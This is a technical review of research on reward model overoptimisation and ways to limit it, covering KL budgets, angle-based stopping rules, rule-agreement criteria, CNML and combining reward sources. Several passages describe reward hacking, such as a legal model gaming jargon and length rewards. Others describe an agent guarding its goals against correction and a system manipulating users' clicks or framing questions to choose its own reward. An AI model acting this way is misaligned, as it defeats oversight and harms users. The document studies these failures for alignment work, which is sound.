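*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula for the reinforcement learning curves also fitted how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

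The missing trend for the amount of feedback was the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, every possible answer has an independent gold reward, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The feedback consists of M comparisons, and the policy may move at most K nats from a base policy that ignores rewards. They prove that its average improvement over the base policy is at most

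σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The limit from K can be understood through the best of n draws from a normal distribution, which is on average about σ√(2 ln n) above the mean when n is large and takes about ln n nats to choose. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. Once K reaches about ln(pM), further optimisation brings no benefit, and ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats.

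Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy with noiseless labels, a formula in √(ln M) accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a formula in ln M and 57.1% for one proportional to M. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the benefit of extra feedback grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. Developers also can't use it to set the budget, because p is unknown for real prompts.

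The theorem sets an upper bound on the improvement but does not predict a decline. In the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to approach the bound, an answer's proxy score is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. A policy's average proxy reward then equals its average gold reward, however hard anyone optimises it, so overoptimisation cannot occur. A reward model would have this property if it averaged over all candidate rewards, weighted by the correct prior and by how well each explains the feedback. When a policy systematically loses gold reward, the reward model either did not average over the candidates or used the wrong prior. Description length supplies a prior through the weights 2^(−L), but that prior is not necessarily correct.

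### Why no single KL budget works

Limiting the KL divergence is still the usual way to restrain a policy, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) includes a KL penalty in the standard training objective. Experiments might seem able to establish a safe limit, in nats, for everyone to use.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. KL counts every change in the distribution of answers, whether or not it affects the reward. A policy that switches from British to American spelling moves a long way in KL without becoming better or worse. A tiny change in which drug it recommends could do serious harm. A budget of ln(pM) nats therefore can't simply be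 carried over to reinforcement learning, especially since Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a method that reweights sampled answers.

Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL, adding a KL penalty to the objective raised the proxy score but gave no measurable advantage in gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much as early stopping would. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

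Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give an example of harm at a very low measured KL. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. Three early checkpoints, out of 476 training steps in all, gave these results:

| Step | KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy on held-out cases |
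|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

A developer with a budget of 0.01 nats would have let this training continue. But the fall in accuracy amounts to 14 cases out of only 84 held out. If the results at steps 15 and 45 were independent samples, a 95% interval for the fall would run from about 2 to 31 percentage points. Sahoo and Shenk also used only one random seed, and a hand-written reward instead of a learned one.

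The policy may not have become worse at law, even though its accuracy on a larger set of 320 cases had fallen from 0.500 to 0.072 by the end of training. Accuracy fell mainly because only 10.9% of responses still included the required answer line, compared with 90% before. The reward for length had pushed responses to the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the answer line at the end. Sahoo and Shenk do not report how many responses lacked this line at the early checkpoints.

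The units also matter, because training software often records KL per token, whereas the best-of-n formula gives it for a whole answer. If the figure of 0.00725 is per token, it comes to about 1 nat over an answer of 136 tokens, the average length near the start of training. That is roughly the KL of picking the best of six answers, which no longer looks negligible. Borrowing a KL budget from another experiment therefore requires knowing whether it was measured per token or per answer.

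### Rare answers with extreme scores

Even a correctly measured KL budget can fail if the reward model gives enormous scores to a few answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the sum of an answer's true value and an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. The paper proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base policy, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL as close to zero as you like.

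The construction makes very high scores slightly more common and leaves the answers otherwise unchanged. Compare a heavy-tailed proxy, which exceeds x with probability 1/x³, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds x with probability e^(−x). Suppose a policy raises the chance of a score above some threshold to the level in the second column:

| Threshold | New chance of exceeding it | KL if heavy-tailed | KL if light-tailed |
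|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

Each of these changes raises the average score by 10 or more. With light tails, this always takes a KL divergence of about 10 nats, but with heavy tails, the KL divergence shrinks as the threshold rises. If the extreme scores come from errors and the true value V is light-tailed, the average of V hardly changes, because nearly all the answers are the same as before. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the penalty is almost zero.

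The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. They scored tens of thousands of random or generated texts and ran an automated search for texts with unusually high scores. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would take over 13 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it couldn't rule out extreme scores elsewhere. Capping the scores would remove the danger, and some of the penalties on reward models effectively do this.

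Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit, provided the true value is itself light-tailed and has no upper bound. Gao and colleagues nevertheless observed overoptimisation, and Kwa and colleagues suggest this was because the errors in Gao and colleagues' reward models depended on the true value of the answers.

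Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a proxy that is unbiased at every level of true value. The true value V follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy score is V plus an error. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. By direct calculation, among answers that score above 5, there are roughly 19,000 mediocre answers with large positive errors for each answer whose true value exceeds 5, and the average true value is only about 0.4. As the threshold rises, this average approaches 1, the top of the noisy range, rather than 0 as Kwa and colleagues state. Their conclusion still holds, because optimisation can never raise the average above 1 even though much better answers exist.

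### Small average error and large regret

A reward model can be almost perfectly accurate on the base policy's answers and still lead to the largest possible regret, which is the reward missed compared with the best available policy.

Suppose a base policy chooses equally often among 1,000 answers to a question. Half are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The reward model scores 999 of them correctly but gives one bad answer a score of 10. Its average error is 0.01 points, and fewer than 0.2% of random pairs include the overrated answer, so a test on fresh comparisons would probably show nothing wrong. The table follows the policy with the highest proxy reward at each level of KL:

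| KL in nats | Share of overrated answers | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 0.14 | 4% | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1.0 | 21% | 2.7 | 0.51 |
| 3.0 | 53% | 5.6 | 0.32 |
| 6.9 | 100% | 10 | 0 |

True reward peaks at a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, and by about 1 nat the policy has lost nearly everything it gained. At 6.9 nats, its regret is 1, the maximum possible. A KL budget limits the damage, but a developer who knew only that the average error was 0.01 couldn't tell where to set it, because the same total error would do no harm if it were spread evenly over all the answers.

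A complexity penalty might remove an isolated exception like this one, but not an error that follows from a short rule, such as a large bonus for the longest answer.

The robot arm that Tien and colleagues trained failed in a similar way. In theoretical work from 2023, cited by Aouad and colleagues, Banghua Zhu and colleagues showed that a policy trained on an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit to comparisons can fail even though the fit converges to the true reward as data accumulate. Training on a pessimistic version of the fit, which lowers the scores of answers with little data, succeeds if the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough.

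### A stopping rule from the angle between two rewards

To guarantee against overoptimisation, a developer needs a limit on how wrong the proxy can be, stated in terms that relate to what the policy does. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses the angle between the proxy and the true reward for this.

They consider an agent with a finite number of situations and actions. The occupancy measure of a policy lists how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Suppose there is one situation with two actions, and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before. The counts add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 10. A policy that takes the first action 70% of the time has the occupancy measure (7, 3), and its total reward is 7 times the reward for the first action plus 3 times the reward for the second.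 In general,

total reward = sum of (occupancy × reward) over all situations and actions

A reward function can therefore be drawn as an arrow in the space of occupancy measures, pointing in the direction in which total reward rises fastest. Policies can differ only in some directions. In the example, the two counts always add up to 10, so raising both rewards by the same amount doesn't change which policy is best. Karwowski and colleagues remove such irrelevant parts by projecting the arrows for the proxy and the true reward onto the directions in which policies can differ, then measure the angle between the projected arrows. The two rewards rank all policies identically if the angle is 0 degrees and in opposite orders if it is 180 degrees.

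This geometry explains why true reward can rise and then fall. The possible occupancy measures form a shape with flat faces. Training that follows the steepest route first moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it can't go further that way, so it moves along the face in a direction that still raises the proxy. This new direction is at a larger angle to the proxy's direction and may lower the true reward.

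The stopping rule follows from asking when that could happen. Let φ be the angle between a training step and the projected proxy. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is then cos φ times the length of the projected proxy, which mathematicians call its norm. If the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, then in the worst case it makes an angle of φ + θ with the step. True reward falls if this is more than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. By Karwowski and colleagues' Corollary 1, training should therefore stop before the first step with

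proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × norm of the projected proxy

Suppose the norm is 1 and three successive steps would gain 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 per unit of distance:

| Step | Gain per unit of distance | φ | Worst angle if θ = 10° | Worst angle if θ = 30° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 26° | 36° | 56° |
| 2 | 0.7 | 46° | 56° | 76° |
| 3 | 0.4 | 66° | 76° | 96° |

With θ at 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, so the developer stops before the third step. With θ at 10 degrees, sin θ is 0.17 and training continues. The decision changes at about 24 degrees. (The pseudocode printed in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round, so anyone implementing the rule should follow the corollary.)

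The rule is very cautious because it rules out a step that could gain much more true reward than it could lose. At 30 degrees, the third step would lose at most 0.11 units of true reward per unit of distance, for a true reward of norm 1. If the true reward lay 30 degrees from the proxy on the side nearer to the step, the same step would gain 0.80.

Corollary 1 assumes that the gain per unit of distance never increases from one step to the next. Steepest ascent has this property, and Karwowski and colleagues expect most training methods to have it approximately. Under this assumption, the policy at the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward of any policy along the training path. If the assumption fails, the rule still prevents a drop in true reward but may stop at a worse point than necessary.

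They also derive a penalty for finding the best worst-case policy overall, not just along one path. The objective is the part of the occupancy measure along the proxy's arrow minus tan θ times the part at right angles to it. The penalty strength, tan θ, is about 0.18 when θ is 10 degrees and 0.58 when it is 30. This strength follows from a stated limit on the proxy's error, whereas developers tune the strength of penalties on reward models using held-out judgements.

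### What the rule loses and what it needs

Karwowski and colleagues collected 30,400 data points testing the rule on grid worlds, randomly generated environments and decision trees, with randomly chosen true rewards and proxies at various angles from them. Ordinary optimisation led to a drop in true reward in 19.3% of the experiments, and the stopping rule prevented the drop in every case. But stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle between the proxy and the true reward was small.

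The 19.3% figure reflects how the environments and rewards were sampled, so it doesn't estimate how often language models overoptimise. It does help explain the losses, because in about four out of five experiments there was no drop to prevent, and any reward lost by stopping brought no benefit. The rule is most useful where a fall in true reward would be much worse than a missed improvement.

This stopping rule would be hard to apply to a language model. Each situation would be a prompt plus the text written so far, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 possible texts of 100 tokens. A developer could estimate occupancy measures from samples, but Karwowski and colleagues warn that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

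The rule also needs an upper limit on the angle θ. If that limit is too low, the policy can lose as much true reward as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the learning algorithm and the amount of data, or from expert judgements of the true reward.

Held-out accuracy is a poor substitute for such an estimate. In the example with 1,000 answers, the average error is only 0.01 points, but the angle between the proxy and the true reward is about 33 degrees. The angle depends on the errors, regardless of how often the base policy produces the mis-scored answers.

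Description length doesn't determine the limit either. Rule B and its "corrong" twin can have the same length and the same Occam bound. If rule B is the intended reward, a reward model that follows it has an angle of zero, but a model that follows the twin could have a large angle. A developer who set θ by description length would treat the two models alike.

### Pausing some updates but not others

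A KL budget and the angle rule both limit policy training as a whole. Neither helps much if the earliest updates already teach the policy the wrong goal, which might happen if "don't get caught being misleading" is at least as easy to learn as "don't be misleading". Another approach is to continue training but block only the reward-driven updates that are likely to make the policy's goal worse.

This approach suits an agent that has separate learning processes for facts and goals. One process improves the agent's model of the world, and the other adjusts its goals to match the reward more closely. If the reward contains errors, the second process will eventually fit them too. Developers could pause goal learning in some situations while the agent kept learning facts. A KL penalty keeps the agent's behaviour close to what it was before, whereas pausing goal learning would still let the agent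 do new things if it learned that they served its existing goals.

Human compassion may develop in a similar way. People seem to learn concern for others largely from being with them, and most don't gradually lose it despite many chances to benefit at the expense of someone who is absent and will never find out. This may be because the brain updates its sense of what hurts other people mainly when someone is present, and keeps using what it has learned when nobody is. This is a hypothesis, and it doesn't show that the same method would work for an AI system.

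A chatbot developer might apply reward updates only to answers whose claims annotators had carefully checked. In the earlier example, this would remove most of the evidence for the rule about getting caught, which came from misleading answers that annotators had approved. But if annotators caught every misleading answer they checked, both rules would fit the remaining feedback perfectly, and the outcome would depend on which rule the network learned more easily. The developer would also have to know which approvals to distrust.

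Pausing updates too early also has dangers. One is path dependence, where the agent's final goals depend on what it learned first, which may vary with the order of the training cases or even the random seed. If training instead runs until the goals match the reward function, developers can at least examine that function and ask what would score highest. The agent might also start to protect its goals by avoiding experiences that would change them, as someone might refuse to try cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. Developers would welcome this if the goals were already good, but it would stop them from correcting bad ones.

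The more serious danger is that the concepts in a goal are unstable. Suppose training makes an agent want to be helpful, and developers then pause changes to that goal. The agent's concept of helpfulness combines associations such as doing what people ask, pleasing them and making them better off, and these can conflict in new situations. If the agent discovers that it could persuade users to want something else that would make them happier, its goal may not determine whether doing so counts as helping. A person could consult their moral reactions, but an agent without similar reactions might decide in a way that people would find bizarre.

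Current language models often give sensible answers about strange moral cases, which is some evidence that the danger is smaller than it sounds. However, their training text includes much fiction and philosophy about such cases, so they may do worse on situations nobody has written about. Developers could prevent the concept from drifting by freezing it along with the goal, but the agent could not then learn anything new about what helping people involves.

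## Deciding which new cases a learned reward covers

Stopping policy training early limits how far the policy moves from familiar answers, but the reward model still scores every answer the policy writes along the way. A developer could also restrict which answers the scores apply to. So far, description length has only selected a single rule, which scores every case, however unfamiliar. A set of rules is more useful here because different rules can score the same case differently. Karwowski and colleagues' angle rule already uses such a set, since it accounts for every reward within a given angle of the proxy.

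### Agreement among near-shortest rules

A developer can keep every rule whose two-part code is at most k bits longer than the shortest, rather than only the rule with the shortest code. If all the remaining rules prefer the same answer in a new pair, the developer applies the learned reward. Otherwise, the developer leaves the pair unscored or asks a person. With k at 10, the developer ignores only rules that are more than a thousand times less plausible than the best one.

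This table applies the criterion to rule A (prefer the longer answer) and rule B (prefer the correct one) when a long, wrong answer competes with a short, correct one:

| Comparisons | Rule in the lead | Lead in bits | Rules kept if k = 10 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A | 14.6 | A | Long, wrong answer wins |
| 100 | B | 1.7 | A and B | A person decides |
| 150 | B | 18.1 | B | Short, correct answer wins |

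After 100 comparisons, the odds favour B by only about 3 to 1, so it makes sense to ask a person. Both rules prefer a long, correct answer to a short, wrong one, so the developer can still score such pairs automatically.

After 50 comparisons, A is ahead by odds of about 25,000 to 1. B is no longer on the list, so nothing signals a problem, and the developer confidently extends the wrong rule to long, wrong answers. With k at 10, the criterion refers these answers to a person only between roughly 65 and 125 comparisons. Below that range, when data are scarcest, it selects the wrong rule and refers none of them.

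Raising k to 15 would put B back on the list at 50 comparisons, and so would a shorter description of B. In the pretrained model with ready-made features for length, correctness and completeness, A took 16 bits and B took 32. A's lead after 50 comparisons would then be 0.6 bits, so the case would go to a person even with k = 1. But in the language that adds 30 bits to B, A would still lead by 28.3 bits after 100 comparisons, and the developer would get no warning.

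### Exceptions that nobody has judged

The criterion works better on rule B's "corrong" twin, which reverses B for answers of more than 2,000 words. The two rules agree on shorter answers, so if the extra clause takes 8 bits, the twin stays within 10 bits of B however many of those answers people compare. The developer therefore asks a person about the longer answers, where the rules disagree. In a language where "corrong" is a basic word and B needs the extra clause, the twin is the shorter rule, but the same answers still go to a person. Keeping a list of rules is therefore less sensitive to the choice of language than choosing only the best-scoring one.

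The leading rule applies to a new case only if no exception covering that case can be stated in k bits or fewer, leaving aside exceptions that some judgement counts against. If a category is easy to name and absent from the data, such as mathematical proofs, its members go to a person. An exception for one particular answer about the Nile takes many bits to specify, so it doesn't prevent the developer from scoring that answer. This is a sensible account of scope, and nobody has to guess in advance which categories will matter.

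A single judgement can bring a category within scope. If a person compares two answers of more than 2,000 words and picks the correct one, the twin makes another error. After 100 comparisons, that error adds about 5 bits to the twin's total, which makes it 13 bits higher than B's and removes the twin from the list.

However, a larger k lets in more exceptions. A code can have about a thousand 10-bit clauses and about a million 20-bit clauses. Once k is large enough, almost all new cases fall under an exception, and the developer has to ask about them.

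### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove results about a similar criterion. Their learner copies a demonstrator's actions instead of learning a reward. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, which could be 2^(−L) for a program of length L. The learner updates these weights as the demonstrator acts, and keeps every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the more probable ones.

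For each possible action, the learner finds the lowest probability that any remaining model gives it, and takes the action with that probability. If one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, the lowest figures are 0.6 for "yes" and 0.1 for "no". They add up to 0.7, so the learner asks the demonstrator the other 30% of the time.

In a toy test, a travel agent recommended restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation settled four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each question, a client wanted "yes" a third of the time, two thirds of the time or always, so there were 531,441 possible models of the agent. Clients quit if the recommendations clearly stopped matching their tastes. With α at 10^(−14), the learner queried the agent roughly 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs, and no client ever quit. Clients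 wanted recommendations on only about three eighths of the steps, so the learner queried the agent on roughly 4% of requests.

An α of 10^(−14) corresponds to a k of about 46 bits, which would easily keep rule B on the list after 50 comparisons. Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of the true model ever leaving the list is at most α divided by the model's prior weight. If the true rule takes 40 bits, this bound is about 1%. Setting k about 7 bits above the length of the true rule therefore keeps the risk to about 1% or less. That would be a principled way to set k, but it requires knowing how long the intended rule is in the chosen language. The paper offers no general guidance on estimating that length and identifies no clear standard for choosing the language.

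They also prove that the learner asks less and less often, but their bound on its asking is extremely loose. In the restaurant example, the bound limits the expected sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about 10^50, although over 32,768 steps that sum could never exceed 32,768. Each extra bit of k makes the bound eight times larger. The evidence that asking can be infrequent enough to be practical therefore comes from the toy test.

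All of these guarantees assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models, but no list of programs is likely to include an exact model of a human judge. An imitator would also copy the judge's mistakes. If it learned from the annotators who missed one misleading answer in ten, it would be trained to miss them too.

### Networks that agree for the wrong reason

Nobody can list all the rules a large neural network might learn, so developers often train several networks and check whether they agree. But if every network favours simple functions, they may all learn the same shortcut, and their agreement will look like evidence that the shortcut is right.

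Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used photos of birds to demonstrate the problem. They removed all the training photos of waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. Two networks trained in the ordinary way reached 34.8% accuracy on the worst group of test photos. Using a few extra labels to pick the better of the two raised this to 36.0%, so the networks must have made much the same mistakes.

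The DivDis method trains one network with two outputs, called heads, which must both predict the training labels. Training also pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence on a further set of unlabelled photos, which include unusual combinations of bird and background. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could disagree everywhere by using the same feature and always giving the opposite answer. A person then labels 16 of the photos on which the heads differ most, and the developer keeps the more accurate head. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 82.4%, and each training step took about twice as much time and memory as usual.

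The method did less well on a standard set of celebrity photos, where its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%. Among rival methods tuned on average accuracy, the best reached 40.6% on that group, but the same method reached 81.1% when tuned on worst-group accuracy.

To apply DivDis to a reward model, a developer could train two heads on pairs in which length and correctness agree, and supply unlabelled pairs that include long, wrong answers. One head might then follow rule A and the other rule B, and a few judgements would be enough to choose between them. DivDis does not penalise a head for complexity, so B's extra 30 bits would not necessarily exclude it. However, Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on image and text classification, where labels are less noisy than human preferences. The developer would also need unlabelled answers like those the policy will write later, and these keep changing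 as the policy trains.

Disagreement between the heads is also a poor guide to when to abstain. Training pushes them to differ, so their disagreement shows that the labels don't settle a case, but not how plausible each answer is. A developer who asked a person about every such case would ask many questions about far-fetched alternatives.

### Fitting a new case both ways

Conditional normalised maximum likelihood (CNML), a method from the MDL literature, checks how open a case is without keeping a list of rules. To judge a new pair of answers, a and b, the developer trains the network twice. One training set adds the claim that a won to the existing comparisons, and the other adds the claim that b won. Write p_a for the probability the first network gives to a winning, and p_b for the probability the second gives to b winning. Then

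P(a preferred to b) = p_a / (p_a + p_b)

On a familiar kind of pair, the network might fit the expected verdict with probability 0.97 but the opposite one with only 0.10, because many similar comparisons contradict that verdict. CNML then gives the expected verdict a probability of 0.97 / (0.97 + 0.10), or about 0.91. On a pair unlike any in the data, the network might fit one verdict with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.93, so CNML gives each about 0.5 and the developer should abstain. The denominator resembles the complexity term in refined MDL, but it sums the best fits over the possible labels of one case instead of over whole data sets.

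If each kind of case has its own parameter, CNML reduces to counting. A verdict that people have given w times in n judgements gets probability (w + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 with no judgements and 0.9 after eight unanimous ones.

*MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) used CNML to learn rewards for simulated robots and maze-runners from examples of success. A classifier learned to separate successful states from those the agent had already visited, and its estimated probability of success served as the reward. In one maze, an ordinary classifier trained to convergence gave almost no reward except at the goal. Weight decay and early stopping made the reward smoother but misleading. Agents got stuck just across a wall from the goal, where the reward was high but the remaining path was long. CNML gave some reward to unvisited places, which encouraged the agent to keep exploring. The CNML method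 often outperformed earlier methods on the paper's seven tasks.

A chatbot developer deciding which answers a learned reward covers would need to treat a CNML probability near 0.5 as a reason to withhold the score, a use that Li and colleagues did not test. An unfamiliar answer with a probability of 0.5 scores higher than a familiar bad answer with a probability of 0.1, so a policy trained directly on CNML scores would move towards answers nobody has judged. That helps an agent explore a simulated maze, but the developer wants to keep the policy away from such answers.

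Exact CNML is also slow. It took 15 to 21 seconds per input, compared with less than a thousandth of a second for an ordinary classifier. Robohub's *Making RL tractable by learning more informative reward functions* (2021) estimates that training one agent this way would take over a month. Li and colleagues therefore prepared the network in advance so that one step of gradient descent could adapt it to either label, which cut the time to about 0.009 seconds per input.

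For almost every new pair, a large network that can memorise any label can fit either verdict, so exact CNML would give each verdict a probability of about 0.5 and the developer would abstain. Taking only one gradient step limits how much the network can memorise, but the step size then helps determine which cases are in scope.

### When two sources of feedback conflict

Sometimes a developer already has two rewards, learned from different kinds of evidence. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives an example in which Alice says she wants avocado toast, but her past choices suggest she prefers cake. A method that learns from her words assigns a high probability to her preferring toast, while one that learns from her behaviour assigns a high probability to cake. Bayes' rule would multiply the two sets of probabilities, which leaves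 every reward with a probability near zero, and rescaling these to add up to 1 probably gives a meaningless result.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' method, multitask inverse reward design (MIRD), starts with two rewards and falls back on a broader set. It simulates an agent pursuing each reward, mixes the two kinds of behaviour in a random proportion, and infers a reward that would explain the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions produces a range of rewards between the original two. They prove that optimising any reward in this range earns at least as much true reward, on average, as optimising the worse of the original two.

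In a test of MIRD, an agent in a small simulated kitchen could turn flour into pasta, or into dough for either cake or toast, and could not reverse either step. One input reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Every reward in MIRD's range leads to cake or toast, so the agent made dough. A more cautious variant allows each source to be wrong about any single food. It therefore includes the possibility that Alice cares only about pasta, so the agent left the flour alone.

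Which result is better depends on whether the sources are trustworthy. Leaving the flour wastes time if they are, while making dough destroys a good option if they aren't. In another test, where dough was the right choice, both versions occasionally did nothing. The cautious variant also has to consider up to 2^n combinations when the rewards differ on n features, which is over a million for 20 features. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that even in the simpler version, drawing each reward could take too much computation to be practical in realistic settings.

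MIRD is cautious only where its sources conflict. If annotators' comparisons and users' behaviour both overvalue long answers, every reward in the range will overvalue them too.

### When the features in a reward come apart

Words like "happiness" usually refer to a set of features that tend to occur together, such as feeling good, smiling and reporting in a survey that one is happy. Armstrong calls it model splintering when those features separate and the word no longer clearly applies. Concept extrapolation means extending the word to such cases.

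*Reward splintering for AI design* describes a hypothetical AI system that people rate after each conversation by clicking "happy" or "disappointed". The system later learns to recognise smiles and finds that, in its training data, people smile almost exactly when they click "happy". The reward could therefore depend on clicks or on smiles, but the difference doesn't matter until a smiling person leaves without filling in the survey, or a bored person clicks at random. The system's own actions can also separate the two, for example if it learns to make people click "happy" without making them happy.

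Armstrong suggests weighting each candidate reward by how well it fits the labelled data and how simple it is. The system then compares the most it could earn under each candidate separately with the most it could earn under the weighted mixture. If the candidates are clicks and smiles, weighted equally, and each could reach 10 on its own but the best compromise averages 6, the gap is 4. When the gap passes some threshold, the system should become cautious or ask for advice.

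This measure can allow more than the agreement criterion. Rules A and B disagree about long, wrong answers, but a policy that writes full, correct answers could do well under both, so the gap may be small. The developer would not need to decide which rule is right until the policy had to choose between length and correctness.

Simplicity has a modest role in deciding how to extend a learned reward to new cases. Preferring the shortest description would probably favour clicks over smiles, because a click is a single recorded bit and recognising a smile takes a complicated program. Most people would choose smiles, or rather the feeling behind them, because they value happiness as an inner state. Armstrong lists simplicity as one of several preferences people have about their own preferences, along with consistency, conservatism, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. He doesn't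 explain how to weigh these against each other, so they can't replace a numerical criterion, but they give a reason to reject the simplest extension when people would object to it.

### The costs of abstaining and the value of edge cases

It is hard to let a reward model abstain during reinforcement learning, because the algorithm needs a number for every answer it learns from. If unscored answers count as zero and typical answers score 2, the policy learns to avoid anything new. If typical answers score −2, it learns to produce answers the reward model can't score. The developer could skip those answers, but then the policy learns nothing from them. Having people judge them takes a lot of work. If the policy writes a million answers and the developer refers 4% of them, the rate in the restaurant test, people have to make 40,000 judgements, two thirds as many as in a data set of 60,000 comparisons.

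A few well-chosen judgements may help more than any criterion. After 50 comparisons, rule B would need about 45 more of the usual kind to catch up with rule A. If the developer instead asks people only to compare long, wrong answers with short, correct ones, and they choose the correct answer each time, B overtakes A after six. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' method did better on their bird task with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels changed which goal the agent usually pursued.

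To collect such judgements, someone has to know which cases to ask about. With k at 10, the agreement criterion would not have flagged long, wrong answers after 50 comparisons. DivDis can find such cases, but only among the unlabelled examples it receives. The annotators must also be able to tell that the long answer is wrong.

In some new situations, people have no settled preference. Armstrong points out in *Beyond the human training distribution* that their view may depend on how they heard about the situation or which analogy came to mind first. An AI system that can predict how people will answer differently worded questions could choose its own reward by choosing the question. He proposes training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions, but expects this to stop working once the system can also predict and influence which questions people will call manipulative.
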